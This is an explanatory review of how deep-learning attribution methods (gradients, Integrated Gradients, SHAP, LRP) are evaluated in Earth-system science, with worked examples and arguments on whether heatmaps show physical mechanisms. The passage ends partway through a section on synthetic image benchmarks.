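# Evaluating explanations of deep learning in Earth-system science: does an attribution reflect a physical mechanism?

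## What an attribution is and what it would take for it to show a mechanism

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a family of techniques for finding which parts of an input mattered to a model's prediction. Earth scientists apply it mostly to neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights that a computer fits to past data. These networks now forecast weather, predict climate variations months ahead and interpret satellite images, but nobody can tell from the weights why a given input map led to a given forecast. The output of an XAI method, called an explanation, is usually a second map with one number for every grid point of the input. Scientists often interpret these maps as evidence about the physical world. For example, if the numbers are large over a stretch of ocean, they may infer that this part of the ocean drives the weather being predicted. Researchers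 have devised several tests of whether such interpretations are correct, based on quite different kinds of evidence.

*Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks* (Barnes, Toms and colleagues, 2020) trained a small network to predict whether air temperature near Seattle would be above or below normal three months later. Its input was one month of global sea-surface temperatures, given as 4,050 grid values. On 168 test months from 2006 to 2019, the network was right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The network also outputs a confidence for each forecast, and accuracy rose to 82% among the most confident tenth, though that is only about 17 forecasts. The paper then used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the network's output back through its layers to the input, to make heatmaps for 63 confident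 and correct forecasts. In the average of these maps, the brightest region was the tropical eastern Pacific. This is where the El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO) occurs, an irregular swing between warm (El Niño) and cold (La Niña) surface water that affects weather around the world.

Barnes and colleagues described the highlighted regions as by far the most important product of their study because of the insight they give into physical mechanisms. Near the end of the paper, however, they noted that the method alone does not account for causation. Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019) had similarly proposed, in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, that the ultimate scientific aim of training a network could be to interpret it rather than to use its output.

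### Three claims behind one heatmap

Anyone who reads the Seattle heatmap as a finding about El Niño is making three claims. The first is about forecast skill, or how closely the network's predictions match what happened. The second is that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what this particular network does with its input. An explanation can be faithful even if the network has learned nonsense. The third is about physical realism. It holds if the network's output depends on ocean temperatures in the way that Seattle's weather does, so that a cooler tropical Pacific would have shifted the real temperature as it shifts the forecast. A mechanism is the physical process that would carry such a change from the ocean to the city.

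Oh and Jin (2026) draw the same distinctions in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, and argue that skill and faithfulness together do not justify a claim about how the phenomenon works.

Even in an easy problem, an attribution can be faithful to the network without showing a physical mechanism. Toms and colleagues trained a network to tell El Niño months from La Niña months using global sea-surface temperatures. The labels came from the Niño3.4 index, the average temperature anomaly in one box of the east-central tropical Pacific, so by definition they depend only on temperatures in that box. The network classified all 168 test months correctly. Its average LRP heatmap was concentrated on the tropical Pacific, as it should be, but also showed relevance in part of the North Pacific, which the team explained by a well-known correlation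 between that region and ENSO. If the heatmap is faithful, the network was using the North Pacific as a proxy for ENSO. Warming the North Pacific alone would not change the index but might change the network's output.

Held-out observations are enough to measure forecast skill. The other two claims need their own tests, and most tests provide much more evidence about one than the other.

| Kind of test | What researchers compare | Claim the test bears on |
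|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data with known contributions | The explanation and the correct contributions | Faithfulness, if the network has learned the known function closely |
| Correlated inputs and retrained networks | Explanations of networks with similar skill | Physical realism: whether skill pins down one set of learned dependencies |
| Idealised systems with known equations | The explanation and a counterpart computed from the equations | Physical realism |
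| Adjoints of weather models (linearised versions that carry sensitivities backwards in time) | The network's sensitivities and the physical model's | Physical realism, as far as the physical model is right |
| Sanity checks and metrics without ground truth | Explanations or outputs before and after a change to weights or inputs | Faithfulness |
| Known climate processes | The heatmap and what experts expect | Physical realism, if the explanation is faithful |
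| Labelled satellite images | The heatmap and the labelled object | A mixture of faithfulness and physical realism |
| Interventions | The output before and after a deliberate change | Faithfulness; physical realism only if the physical system responds alike |

### Sensitivity

All of these tests presuppose a definition of what the explanation measures, and the common methods measure different things. Two inputs are enough to show how. Write F for the function that the network computes, and let

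F(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3·x₂, at the input (2, −1), where F = 4 − 3 = 1.

For example, x₁ could be the temperature anomaly at a place 2 degrees warmer than usual, and x₂ the anomaly at a place 1 degree colder than usual.

The simplest explanation is the gradient, the partial derivative of the output with respect to each input:

Sᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ, taken at x.

In the example, the gradient is (2x₁, 3) = (4, 3). Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises F by about 0.04, and raising x₂ by 0.01 raises F by 0.03. A gradient is therefore a sensitivity, the response to a small change from the present state. Weather forecasters have long computed the same quantity for physical models using adjoints, and Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, treat the gradient of a network as its direct counterpart.

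A gradient does not show how the output reached its present value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-input example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard building block of many networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, even though x is the only input and accounts for the whole rise.

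### Contributions

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution relative to a baseline x′, a reference input, as a list of numbers (A₁, …, Aₙ) in which Aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x). A natural requirement is completeness, which means that the contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the prediction and the prediction at the baseline.

Input×Gradient multiplies each input by its sensitivity:

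Aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ.

The method is exact for a linear function with a baseline of zero. In the example, it gives attributions of (8, −3), which sum to 5, but F(2, −1) − F(0, 0) is 1. The whole error is in the attribution to x₁. The method applies the slope at x₁ = 2, which is 4, to the entire distance from 0 to 2, but the slope rises from 0 over that distance and averages 2.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, uses the average slope. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradient on the way:

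Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

With a zero baseline, x₁ now receives 2 × 2 = 4 and x₂ receives −1 × 3 = −3. These add up to 1, as completeness requires. By the chain rule, the rate at which F changes along the line is the sum over all inputs of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating each term from x′ to x gives one input's attribution, so the attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, a computer approximates the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points on the line.

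Occlusion needs no derivatives. The researcher sets one input to zero, runs the network again, and records the change:

Aᵢ = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ set to 0).

In the example, the results are 1 − (−3) = 4 and 1 − 4 = −3, the same as for Integrated Gradients, because x₁ and x₂ act separately in F. When inputs interact, the effect of removing one depends on which others are still present, and the single-input effects need not add up to the effect of removing all the inputs together.

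Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with interaction by averaging. Let v(S) be the prediction when only the inputs in a set S are present. The Shapley value of input i is its average effect on joining, over all sets S that do not contain it:

Aᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The factorials weight the sets so that every order in which the inputs could arrive counts equally. For the example, the Shapley values are again (4, −3). The methods give different answers for a function such as min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values give each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who work through this case, concede that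 preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Occlusion gives (1, 1), because removing either input lowers the minimum to zero, so it counts the same unit of output twice.

Computing Shapley values also requires the researcher to decide what it means for an input to be absent. They can replace it with a baseline value or average over the values that usually accompany the remaining inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two options agree only when the inputs are independent, which neighbouring patches of ocean are not. Using baseline values creates off-manifold inputs, artificial maps that the physical system would never produce, such as a Pacific in full El Niño with scattered points at exactly their normal temperature. An exact calculation is also impractical for large inputs because it runs over every subset of them, and the Seattle map,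 with its 4,050 values, has 2⁴⁰⁵⁰ subsets. Researchers therefore rely on approximations, most of them under the name SHAP. Deep SHAP computes Shapley values for small components of a network and passes them backwards from one component to the next.

### Relevance propagation

LRP assigns relevance using the network's internal connections. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, frame it as a conservation law, under which the relevance in every layer should sum to the output F(x). The calculation starts by giving the output unit a relevance of F(x). It then distributes that relevance among the units that feed the output unit, and repeats the process layer by layer until it reaches the input.

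The rules differ in how a unit divides its relevance. If unit i has output hᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to unit j, it supplies zᵢⱼ = hᵢ · wᵢⱼ to the total zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where bⱼ is a constant called the bias. Under the z rule, each supplier gets back a share in proportion to what it supplied:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

The bias absorbs part of the relevance, so conservation is only approximate, and the shares can grow without limit when zⱼ is close to zero. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to push the denominator away from zero with a small number ε. The other is to handle positive and negative supplies separately, with weights α and β. The popular alpha-1-beta-0 rule keeps the positive supplies and drops the rest:

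Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ⁺ equals zᵢⱼ if that is positive and zero otherwise, and zⱼ⁺ is the total of the positive terms.

Suppose a network computes the example with one unit that squares x₁ and another that triples x₂, and a final unit that adds their outputs, 4 and −3. The z rule then attributes 4 to x₁ and −3 to x₂. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule attributes 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, so the total is still 1, but the map no longer shows the cold spot that lowered the forecast. Toms and colleagues chose a positive-only rule because it suits classification, where the researcher wants the evidence in favour of a category. They cautioned against it for regression, the prediction of a continuous quantity such as temperature or rainfall, because negative contributions matter as much as positive ones there. In the last step of producing their heatmaps, from the first hidden layer to the ocean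 map, they divided relevance according to the squared weights alone, so a grid point's share of a hidden unit's relevance did not depend on how warm that grid point was.

LRP can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) notes that the z rule coincides with Input×Gradient in a ReLU network. A ReLU network that closely reproduced F and its slopes would therefore assign about 8 to x₁ and −3 to x₂, with the biases absorbing the missing −4. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that any sound method should have implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs get identical attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP as having this property and LRP as lacking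 it. This makes LRP awkward to interpret physically, because the way Seattle's temperature responds to the ocean is a property of a function and doesn't depend on how a network's units are arranged.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | F(x) − F(x′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 3 | – | – |
| Input×Gradient | 8 | −3 | 5 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 4 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion, inputs set to 0 | 4 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
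| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 4 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, z rule, network with a squaring unit | 4 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, alpha-1-beta-0 rule, same network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, −1) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

### How the baseline sets the question

In the table, x₂ has a sensitivity of +3 and, by most methods, a contribution of −3. Both numbers are correct: warming the second place would raise the forecast, but because that place is colder than the baseline, it has lowered the forecast. Someone who read the gradient as a contribution would get the sign wrong. This also happens on maps of realistic size. In an artificial climate problem with known contributions, Mamalakis and colleagues show a case where the gradient is negative over the eastern tropical Pacific and positive over the tropical Atlantic, while the true contributions have the opposite signs.

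The last row of the table changes only the baseline, to (1, −1), where F equals −2. The difference to share out is now 3. Between x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2 the average slope is 3, so x₁ receives a contribution of 3. The other input receives nothing because its value is the same as in the baseline. Changing the baseline has changed the researcher's question from why F is 1 and not 0 to why F is 1 and not −2.

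Attributions depend on the baseline even for a plain weighted sum, so the dependence does not come from the complexity of neural networks. *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) observes that an input's contribution to such a sum is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ᵢ is the input's baseline value, and that attribution is ill-defined without a baseline. The paper demonstrates the effect with a network that takes a map of one year's surface temperatures from a single climate simulation and estimates the global mean temperature averaged over 80 such simulations. For a map of 2022, the network estimated 15.4 °C, and the paper gives four explanations of that estimate.

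With a map of zeros as the baseline, for which the network gives almost 0 °C, the contributions spread over a broad belt between 55°S and 55°N. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline (14.1 °C), they lay mostly over land and the midlatitude oceans and were prominent over the Himalayas, which hardly mattered under the zero baseline. With 2025 as the baseline (15.7 °C), there was only −0.3 °C to distribute, and a strong ENSO pattern in the 2025 map received no attribution, which suggests that the network had learned to disregard ENSO as natural variability. With 2070–2100 as the baseline (18 °C), almost the whole globe contributed negatively. Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave nearly identical maps whenever they shared a baseline, so in this simple network the choice among four reasonable baselines mattered far more than the choice between the two methods.

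Input×Gradient and the z rule implicitly use a baseline of zero, so any input that is zero gets a contribution of zero. What zero means depends on how the researcher prepared the data. Barnes and colleagues subtracted the 1980–2009 mean and a linear trend from every grid point, so zero represents a normal ocean for the time. That is a sensible baseline for a seasonal forecast. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) explicitly uses a similar one, defining an attribution as the part of the departure from an average state that is responsible for the difference in the prediction. But Higgs and colleagues caution that an average state may be off-manifold, because no real month has every grid point at its mean, and the straight line that Integrated Gradients follows can pass through other states without physical meaning.

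Unreported choices of this kind probably explain much of the disagreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) warn in *Finding the right XAI method* that such disagreement can lead to different scientific conclusions in climate research, and that practitioners often pick a method because it is popular or easy to obtain.

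Showing a mechanism requires comparing two states of the world, but even with a well-chosen baseline, an attribution compares only two inputs to a network. Sarpong and Commey separate attribution from causal effect because most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference, and the results become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors seldom state. In the Seattle case, a researcher can replace the eastern tropical Pacific with its average, leave every other grid point unchanged, and watch the network's confidence fall. In the real ocean, one patch of an El Niño cannot disappear while the rest stays in place. To call the patch a driver of Seattle's temperature, the researcher would also need evidence from equations, a physical model or an experiment that the atmosphere responds to a change there as the network does.

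## Why accuracy and faithfulness together do not establish a mechanism

If Oh and Jin are right, even a perfect network would not make such evidence unnecessary. They argue that a network that forecast Seattle's temperature without error, together with a flawless description of what the network does, would not amount to a description of Seattle's weather, and that no improvement in the network or the explanation could change this.

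Their argument involves a phenomenon f, which is the relation in nature between the inputs and the outcome, a network h that approximates f, and an explanation g that approximates h. Tests of reliability, their word for forecast skill, compare h with observed outcomes, and tests of faithfulness compare g with h. A claim about mechanism concerns how f is organised, and neither test uses any information about that. Suppose two networks predict equally well and have equally faithful explanations, but only one works as nature does. They get the same scores on both tests, so neither a higher threshold nor any rule for combining the scores can distinguish them.

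### A proxy with an almost perfect record

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a driver Z, which nobody has recorded, sets both a recorded quantity X and the outcome Y:

X = Z + e, Y = 2Z,

where e is a little random scatter. Z could be the strength of a wind pattern, X the temperature anomaly of a patch of sea that the wind warms, and Y the temperature anomaly of a city downwind. Let Z have a standard deviation of 1 and e one of 0.1. A network trained on pairs of X and Y learns very nearly F(X) = 2X. Its errors are then 2e, with a standard deviation of 0.2 against 2 for Y itself, so it accounts for 99% of the variance in Y. It does equally well on new data from the same source.

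On a day when Z and X both equal 1, the network correctly predicts 2. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give X a contribution of 2, the whole prediction. That attribution is faithful, because the network computes 2X and has no other input. If the patch of sea warmed by one degree while the wind stayed the same, the network's forecast would rise to 4, but the city's temperature would stay at 2, because it depends only on Z.

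If X instead drove Y directly, with a slope of about 2 and a little scatter, it could produce exactly the same records, and therefore the same network, skill and heatmap.

| | Hidden Z drives X and Y | X drives Y |
|---|---|---|
| Function the network learns | about 2X | about 2X |
| Variance in Y it accounts for | 99% | 99% |
| Contribution of X when X = 1 | about 2 | about 2 |
| Change in the forecast if X rises by 1 | about 2 | about 2 |
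| Change in Y if X alone rises by 1 | 0 | about 2 |

Only the last row differs, and to fill it in, someone has to change X in the world or know independently what would happen if X changed. Recording Z as well would be of limited help, because X and Z nearly coincide, and many networks with almost the same accuracy could rely on them to different degrees.

### When more data exposes a proxy

Oh and Jin take their own examples from medicine. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and the networks did well on held-out images. Saliency maps, which are heatmaps of how sensitive the output is to each part of the image, highlighted some lung tissue but also the letters that mark the left or right side of the image. Swapping those letters between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the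 maps had correctly identified something the networks relied on. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which marked their images differently. On images from new hospitals, the networks' performance fell by about half.

Extra data exposed the proxy here only because the proxy's relation to the disease did not hold in every hospital. Oh and Jin suggest that the way staff position a patient's body may be a proxy whose relation does hold, since part of it was consistently related to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. If one network used signs of disease and another used posture, they would make identical predictions as long as disease and posture went together. A validation score could not distinguish them, because it summarises only predictions. The networks would disagree about a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. Researchers would have to create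 that case by editing an image, or look for it in a ward where staff position everyone the same way. Either way, they need knowledge of the disease or the ward that neither the network nor its explanation can supply.

Climate researchers cannot alter one patch of the real ocean, so they have to either search the record for months when the usual correlation failed or alter the patch in a physical model and rely on that model's physics.

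Oh and Jin argue that even a network that agrees with the phenomenon on every input and uses no spurious feature might compute its outputs through steps quite unlike nature's. A scientist whose network happened to share nature's structure would hold a true belief about that structure, but only by luck, because she would have had the same evidence if the structure had been different.

This last case is less decisive than the others because "agrees on every input" is ambiguous. In the proxy example, the network predicts nearly correctly which Y accompanies each value of X, but not which Y would follow if someone set X to that value. A network that predicted both correctly for every input would correctly show which inputs drive the outcome, even if its internal steps had nothing in common with the atmosphere's. That would be enough to call a patch of ocean a driver of Seattle's temperature,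 though the process connecting them would remain unknown. The practical conclusion still holds, because forecasts of held-out months test only which outcomes accompany which inputs. A high score on them is never evidence that a network correctly predicts what would happen if someone changed an input.

### Explanations as hypotheses

Oh and Jin do accept that a faithful explanation of a reliable network can support a more modest claim, about how a phenomenon possibly works rather than how it actually works. Even that claim needs outside support, such as a fit with established theory or a way of testing it, because a heatmap does not show whether a feature matters in nature or was merely useful in the training data.

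Most defenders of explanation methods have this modest use in mind, including Nick Oh, first author of the 2026 paper. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) responds to critics who reject explanations of trained networks because the explanations only approximate what the network does. Oh argues that a completely accurate explanation of a complex network would be as hard to understand as the network, and that a simpler one has to be partly false. Scientific models are also partly false, because they leave things out on purpose, but they still provide understanding as long as scientists know where the simplification stops holding and test what follows from it.

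His main example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Their best network relied more on two less-studied cell types and on nerve structures than on the insulin-producing beta cells, the usual focus of earlier research. The explanations also led the team to measure the distance between fat cells and the pancreas's hormone-producing islets. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that this distance was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes.

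That measurement did not depend on the network, and it showed that the tissue really differs, but not that fat cells harm the islets. The disease might draw fat cells closer, or something else might cause both, as Z does in the example above. Oh concedes that his case rests on a single study and that he has no measurable criterion for when a simplification is good enough. His two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since the earlier one requires empirical validation for knowledge and the later one bases the justification on evidence from outside the network.

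Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, are more specific about what validation requires. An explanation becomes scientific, they argue, when it predicts something that its rivals rule out. They use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E:

power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)],

where every probability takes past evidence into account. The measure runs from −1, when H would perfectly explain the absence of E, to 1, when H perfectly explains E. At zero, the evidence is irrelevant to H.

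Applying the measure to the proxy example shows why forecast skill is such weak evidence for a mechanism. Let H be the hypothesis that the sea patch drives the city's temperature, let the rival be that a hidden wind drives both, and give each an initial probability of 0.5. Another season of accurate forecasts (E) is equally likely under both hypotheses, so P(H | E) and P(H | not E) are both 0.5 and the power is zero. Now suppose someone warms only the patch and the city's temperature does not change. If that result had a probability of 0.05 under H and 0.95 under the rival, the probability of H falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The power is −0.9 for H and 0.9 for the rival.

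Boge and Mosig find that studies often fall short of this standard. Wagner and colleagues trained a network to recognise a genetic subtype of tumour from tissue images, and a heatmap showed that the network used mucus-rich regions, which biologists already connected with that subtype. The heatmap was interpretable only because of existing theory, so the match was not a new test of that theory. Nor was the Seattle heatmap a new test, because meteorologists knew about El Niño's influence long before anyone trained that network.

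Boge and Mosig think a pharmacology study by Feldmann and colleagues passes their test. Feldmann and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish compounds that act on two biological targets from those that act on only one. Shapley values showed that for one pair of targets the classifiers relied on a caffeine-like part of the molecule. The team then found in the literature a separate class of molecules that contained caffeine and also acted on both targets. This new evidence supports the explanation, but it doesn't come from an experiment. Some compounds in the dataset contained the caffeine structure and acted on only one target, so the structure cannot be sufficient for the effect, and the classifiers got almost all of these compounds wrong. Boge and Mosig suggest a stronger test, which is to alter that part of the molecule or to compare large and varied groups of compounds with and without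 it.

In Earth science, Mengaldo's 2025 preprint *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* proposes using explanations mainly as a source of new questions. Scientists would compare the data a network relied on with what they would have expected to matter, and investigate any differences. In the preprint's example, a network that forecasts heatwaves over Indochina relies mostly on rising temperatures in the last two days, and less on high pressure and water vapour. These are known precursors, so the comparison reveals nothing new.

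The proposal assumes that the network is causal. Mengaldo states this openly and warns that spurious correlations could lead scientists to pursue wrong answers. The assumption takes for granted what an attribution would need to show. A referee objected in the *Review of “Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science”* that the procedure can generate false knowledge, not only new knowledge or nothing new. The referee added that comparing a heatmap with expertise reveals only why people think the network used certain data, which is a hypothesis that still needs verification.

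All of these defences therefore depend on someone doing the follow-up work, which seems to be uncommon in machine learning generally. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, which draws on recent conference papers and a survey of practitioners, reports that people often discard the explanations they generate without acting on them.

### Understanding the parts of a model

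Boge and Mosig hold that scientists need to know what information a network uses, but not how it works inside. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, think that trust in a climate model requires more. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. Instrumental understanding means knowing how well a model performs. Statistical understanding means making sense of its behaviour from the relation between inputs and outputs, and they think attribution methods can give no more than this. Component-level understanding means being able to identify the part of the model that causes a failure or a success. They argue that physical climate models earned trust because modellers have repeatedly achieved component-level understanding.

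In 1995, for example, Gleckler and colleagues examined a group of atmospheric models whose results implied that the ocean carried heat northward in parts of the Southern Hemisphere, when it should flow towards the pole. They suspected the models' clouds, whose effects on radiation were known to differ greatly between models. When they recalculated the heat flow using observed values for those effects, it was poleward. More recently, the climate model CESM2 became unstable when researchers used it to simulate the last ice age. The instability disappeared when they restored an older version of the code for cloud particles, which led them to an error in the specified particle concentrations.

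O'Loughlin (2026), in *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science*, adds that scientists who know a model's components can answer a wider range of what-if questions. A heatmap helps with questions about different inputs. Scientists who know which component is responsible for a behaviour can also test whether it would persist with a different cloud scheme by running the model.

To allow the same kind of diagnosis, a neural network would need parts with known roles that researchers can isolate, switch off or replace. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe a weather network built on Fourier transforms, which represent a map as a sum of waves. Its forecasts became unstable before they reached ten days. The developers traced the problem to the transform, which treats the Earth as a flat map that repeats in both directions and so mishandles the poles. With spherical harmonics, the corresponding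 waves on a sphere, the network stayed stable for up to a year. An attribution map would have helped little, because the fault was not in which inputs the network used.

Another example is a network that Beucler and colleagues built to imitate convection, the rising of warm, moist air, in a climate model. They gave one version extra layers that force energy and water to balance exactly. An unconstrained version was the most accurate in the climate it had trained on, but did worse than the constrained one in a climate 4 degrees warmer. Its violation of the conservation laws, measured in W² m⁻⁴, rose from about 460 to about 300,000, while the constrained version's stayed below 10⁻⁸. Because the designers knew what the added layers did, they could attribute the better energy balance to those layers.

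In both examples, however, researchers understood only the part of the network they had designed by hand. Neither example shows what the trained weights in the rest of the network do. The paper's only case of researchers identifying what learned units do comes from image generation, not climate science.

### Is the demand fair?

Physical climate models are not transparent either. They represent clouds and other small-scale processes with parameterisations, simplified formulas whose constants modellers often adjust until the results match observations. O'Loughlin and colleagues acknowledge that such models can be right for the wrong reasons, and that interactions between their components make errors hard to trace.

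*Reviewer comments and our responses* (2024) records the referees' comments and the replies from O'Loughlin and colleagues. Julie Jebeile cited the philosophers Lenhard and Winsberg, who hold that the components of a climate model become so entangled that modellers can hardly ever attribute its successes and failures to particular assumptions. O'Loughlin and colleagues answered that if this were true, the steady improvement of climate models would look like a miracle, though they agreed that the entanglement limits understanding. Imme Ebert-Uphoff, a co-author of several of the attribution studies described above, observed that people build climate models in modules because they could not build such complex systems any other way. Neural networks have no natural modules, and imposing them takes considerable effort and may not always succeed. The team replied that climate researchers would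 have to judge for themselves whether the benefit was worth the effort.

It would be unfair to demand that scientists understand every part of a network before they use its forecasts. No climate model meets that standard, and held-out observations can show that a forecast is useful regardless of what produced it. Beucler and colleagues also trained a version of their network that only penalised violations of the conservation laws, without any special layers, and it too did well in the warmer climate.

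It is much more reasonable to demand partial understanding that helps to find errors than to demand complete understanding. Tuning also does not make physical models equivalent to neural networks. A tuned cloud scheme still outputs an amount of radiation, which satellites can measure, so Gleckler and colleagues could replace the simulated values with observed ones. The intermediate values in an ordinary neural network do not correspond to any measurable quantity unless its designers build it so that they do.

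Even a network with such parts would not automatically reveal a mechanism. In their reply to the referees, O'Loughlin and colleagues say they are concerned with understanding models, not real-world phenomena. Oh and Jin make the related point that the structure researchers build into a network reflects what they already believed, and that the network can still work in its own way below the level of detail this structure fixes. Conservation layers guarantee that the energy adds up, but a network can conserve energy and still represent convection very inaccurately. To find out whether it represents convection correctly, researchers would have to compare its intermediate quantities, or its responses to a change, with measurements or independently known physics.

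## Synthetic data in which every input's contribution is known

Researchers can be certain how a system works if they invented it. They write a formula for the outcome, generate examples from it, train a network on them, and compare the network's heatmaps with the contributions the formula implies. Mamalakis and colleagues brought this approach to the geosciences in 2021. They noted that scientists had until then mostly judged an XAI method by whether its maps looked right for a familiar problem, such as telling El Niño from La Niña. Some had also deleted the highlighted inputs to see how quickly the network's performance fell. A faster fall shows that the inputs one method found were more important than those another found, but both methods may have missed the most important ones.

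### An artificial climate

The outcome in their benchmark is a sum in which every grid point has its own function:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + Cₙ(xₙ).

Mathematicians call such a function additively separable. If every local function satisfies Cᵢ(0) = 0 and the baseline is zero, the contribution of grid point i is Cᵢ(xᵢ), whatever the temperatures at other grid points.

The inputs imitate monthly maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies at 458 grid points, spaced 10 degrees apart. They are a million independent samples from a normal distribution with the same correlations between grid points as observed temperatures. Each local function consists of six straight segments with random slopes, joined at five break points, one of which is always zero. The slopes also follow the observed correlations, so neighbouring points respond similarly. Because the slope can change at zero, warm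 and cold anomalies can have effects of different sizes, as El Niño and La Niña do on rainfall and water supplies outside the tropics.

For example, suppose a local function has a slope of 1 between 0 and 1 and a slope of 3 above that. At x = 2 its value, and so the true contribution, is 1 + 3 = 4. The gradient is 3, and Input×Gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6. Integrated Gradients gives exactly 4, as it would for any function of this kind:

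xᵢ · ∫₀¹ Cᵢ′(αxᵢ) dα = Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(0) = Cᵢ(xᵢ).

Occlusion and Shapley values also give 4, since removing the input always changes the sum by Cᵢ(xᵢ), whichever other inputs are present.

The team trained a dense network, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, the network accounted for slightly more than 99% of the variance in the outcome. A linear regression accounted for only 65%, so the problem is clearly nonlinear. Mamalakis and colleagues generated so many maps because they considered the comparison fair only if the network had learned F almost perfectly.

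Each heatmap's score was its correlation with the map of true contributions. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the z rule of LRP averaged about 0.8 over the test maps. The gradient averaged about zero, and so did SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. The gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution, so these two scores do not show that it is wrong.

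### How a positive-only rule loses the sign

The alpha-1-beta-0 rule of LRP made more troubling errors. In one test map, the tropical Atlantic lowered the outcome, but the rule gave the whole Atlantic positive relevance. In another, where the network predicted a negative outcome, the rule gave no region positive relevance, although some had raised the outcome.

The rule passes relevance down from unit j to unit i in the proportion zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺. This fraction is never negative, so any relevance a unit receives has the same sign as the relevance in the layer above. Applied layer by layer, the rule gives every input a relevance that is either zero or of the same sign as the prediction.

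The map would still be easy to interpret if the rule gave zero to every input that opposed the prediction, but a small network shows why it does not. Let two inputs, a and b, feed two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a), output = h₁ − 2h₂.

For positive inputs, the output is b − a. At a = 1 and b = 3, the output is 2, with contributions of −1 from a and 3 from b. The rule starts with a relevance of 2 at the output and assigns all of it to h₁, ignoring h₂, which contributed −2. Since h₁ received 1 from a and 3 from b, the rule divides the relevance in that ratio, giving 0.5 to a and 1.5 to b. Input a lowered the output, but the map shows it as a positive contribution because the rule counts only the positive one of a's two routes through the network.

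In a network that computed b − a directly, a would have no such route and would get zero. Likewise, when Mamalakis and colleagues applied the rule to a linear model, it highlighted only the inputs with positive contributions. For the dense network, the rule's maps matched the absolute values of the true contributions better than they matched the positive contributions alone. These maps are therefore best treated as a rough guide to which places mattered, whether they raised or lowered the output.

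### Circles and squares

Convolutional networks, which many Earth scientists use for images, scan a map for local patterns, whereas a dense network treats the grid points as an unordered list. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) tests explanations of convolutional networks on synthetic black-and-white images of 65 × 65 pixels, which contain circular and square frames of random number, size and position. The network was trained on 450,000 images to identify which shape covered more pixels in total, and it classified slightly more than 99% of 50,000 other images correctly.

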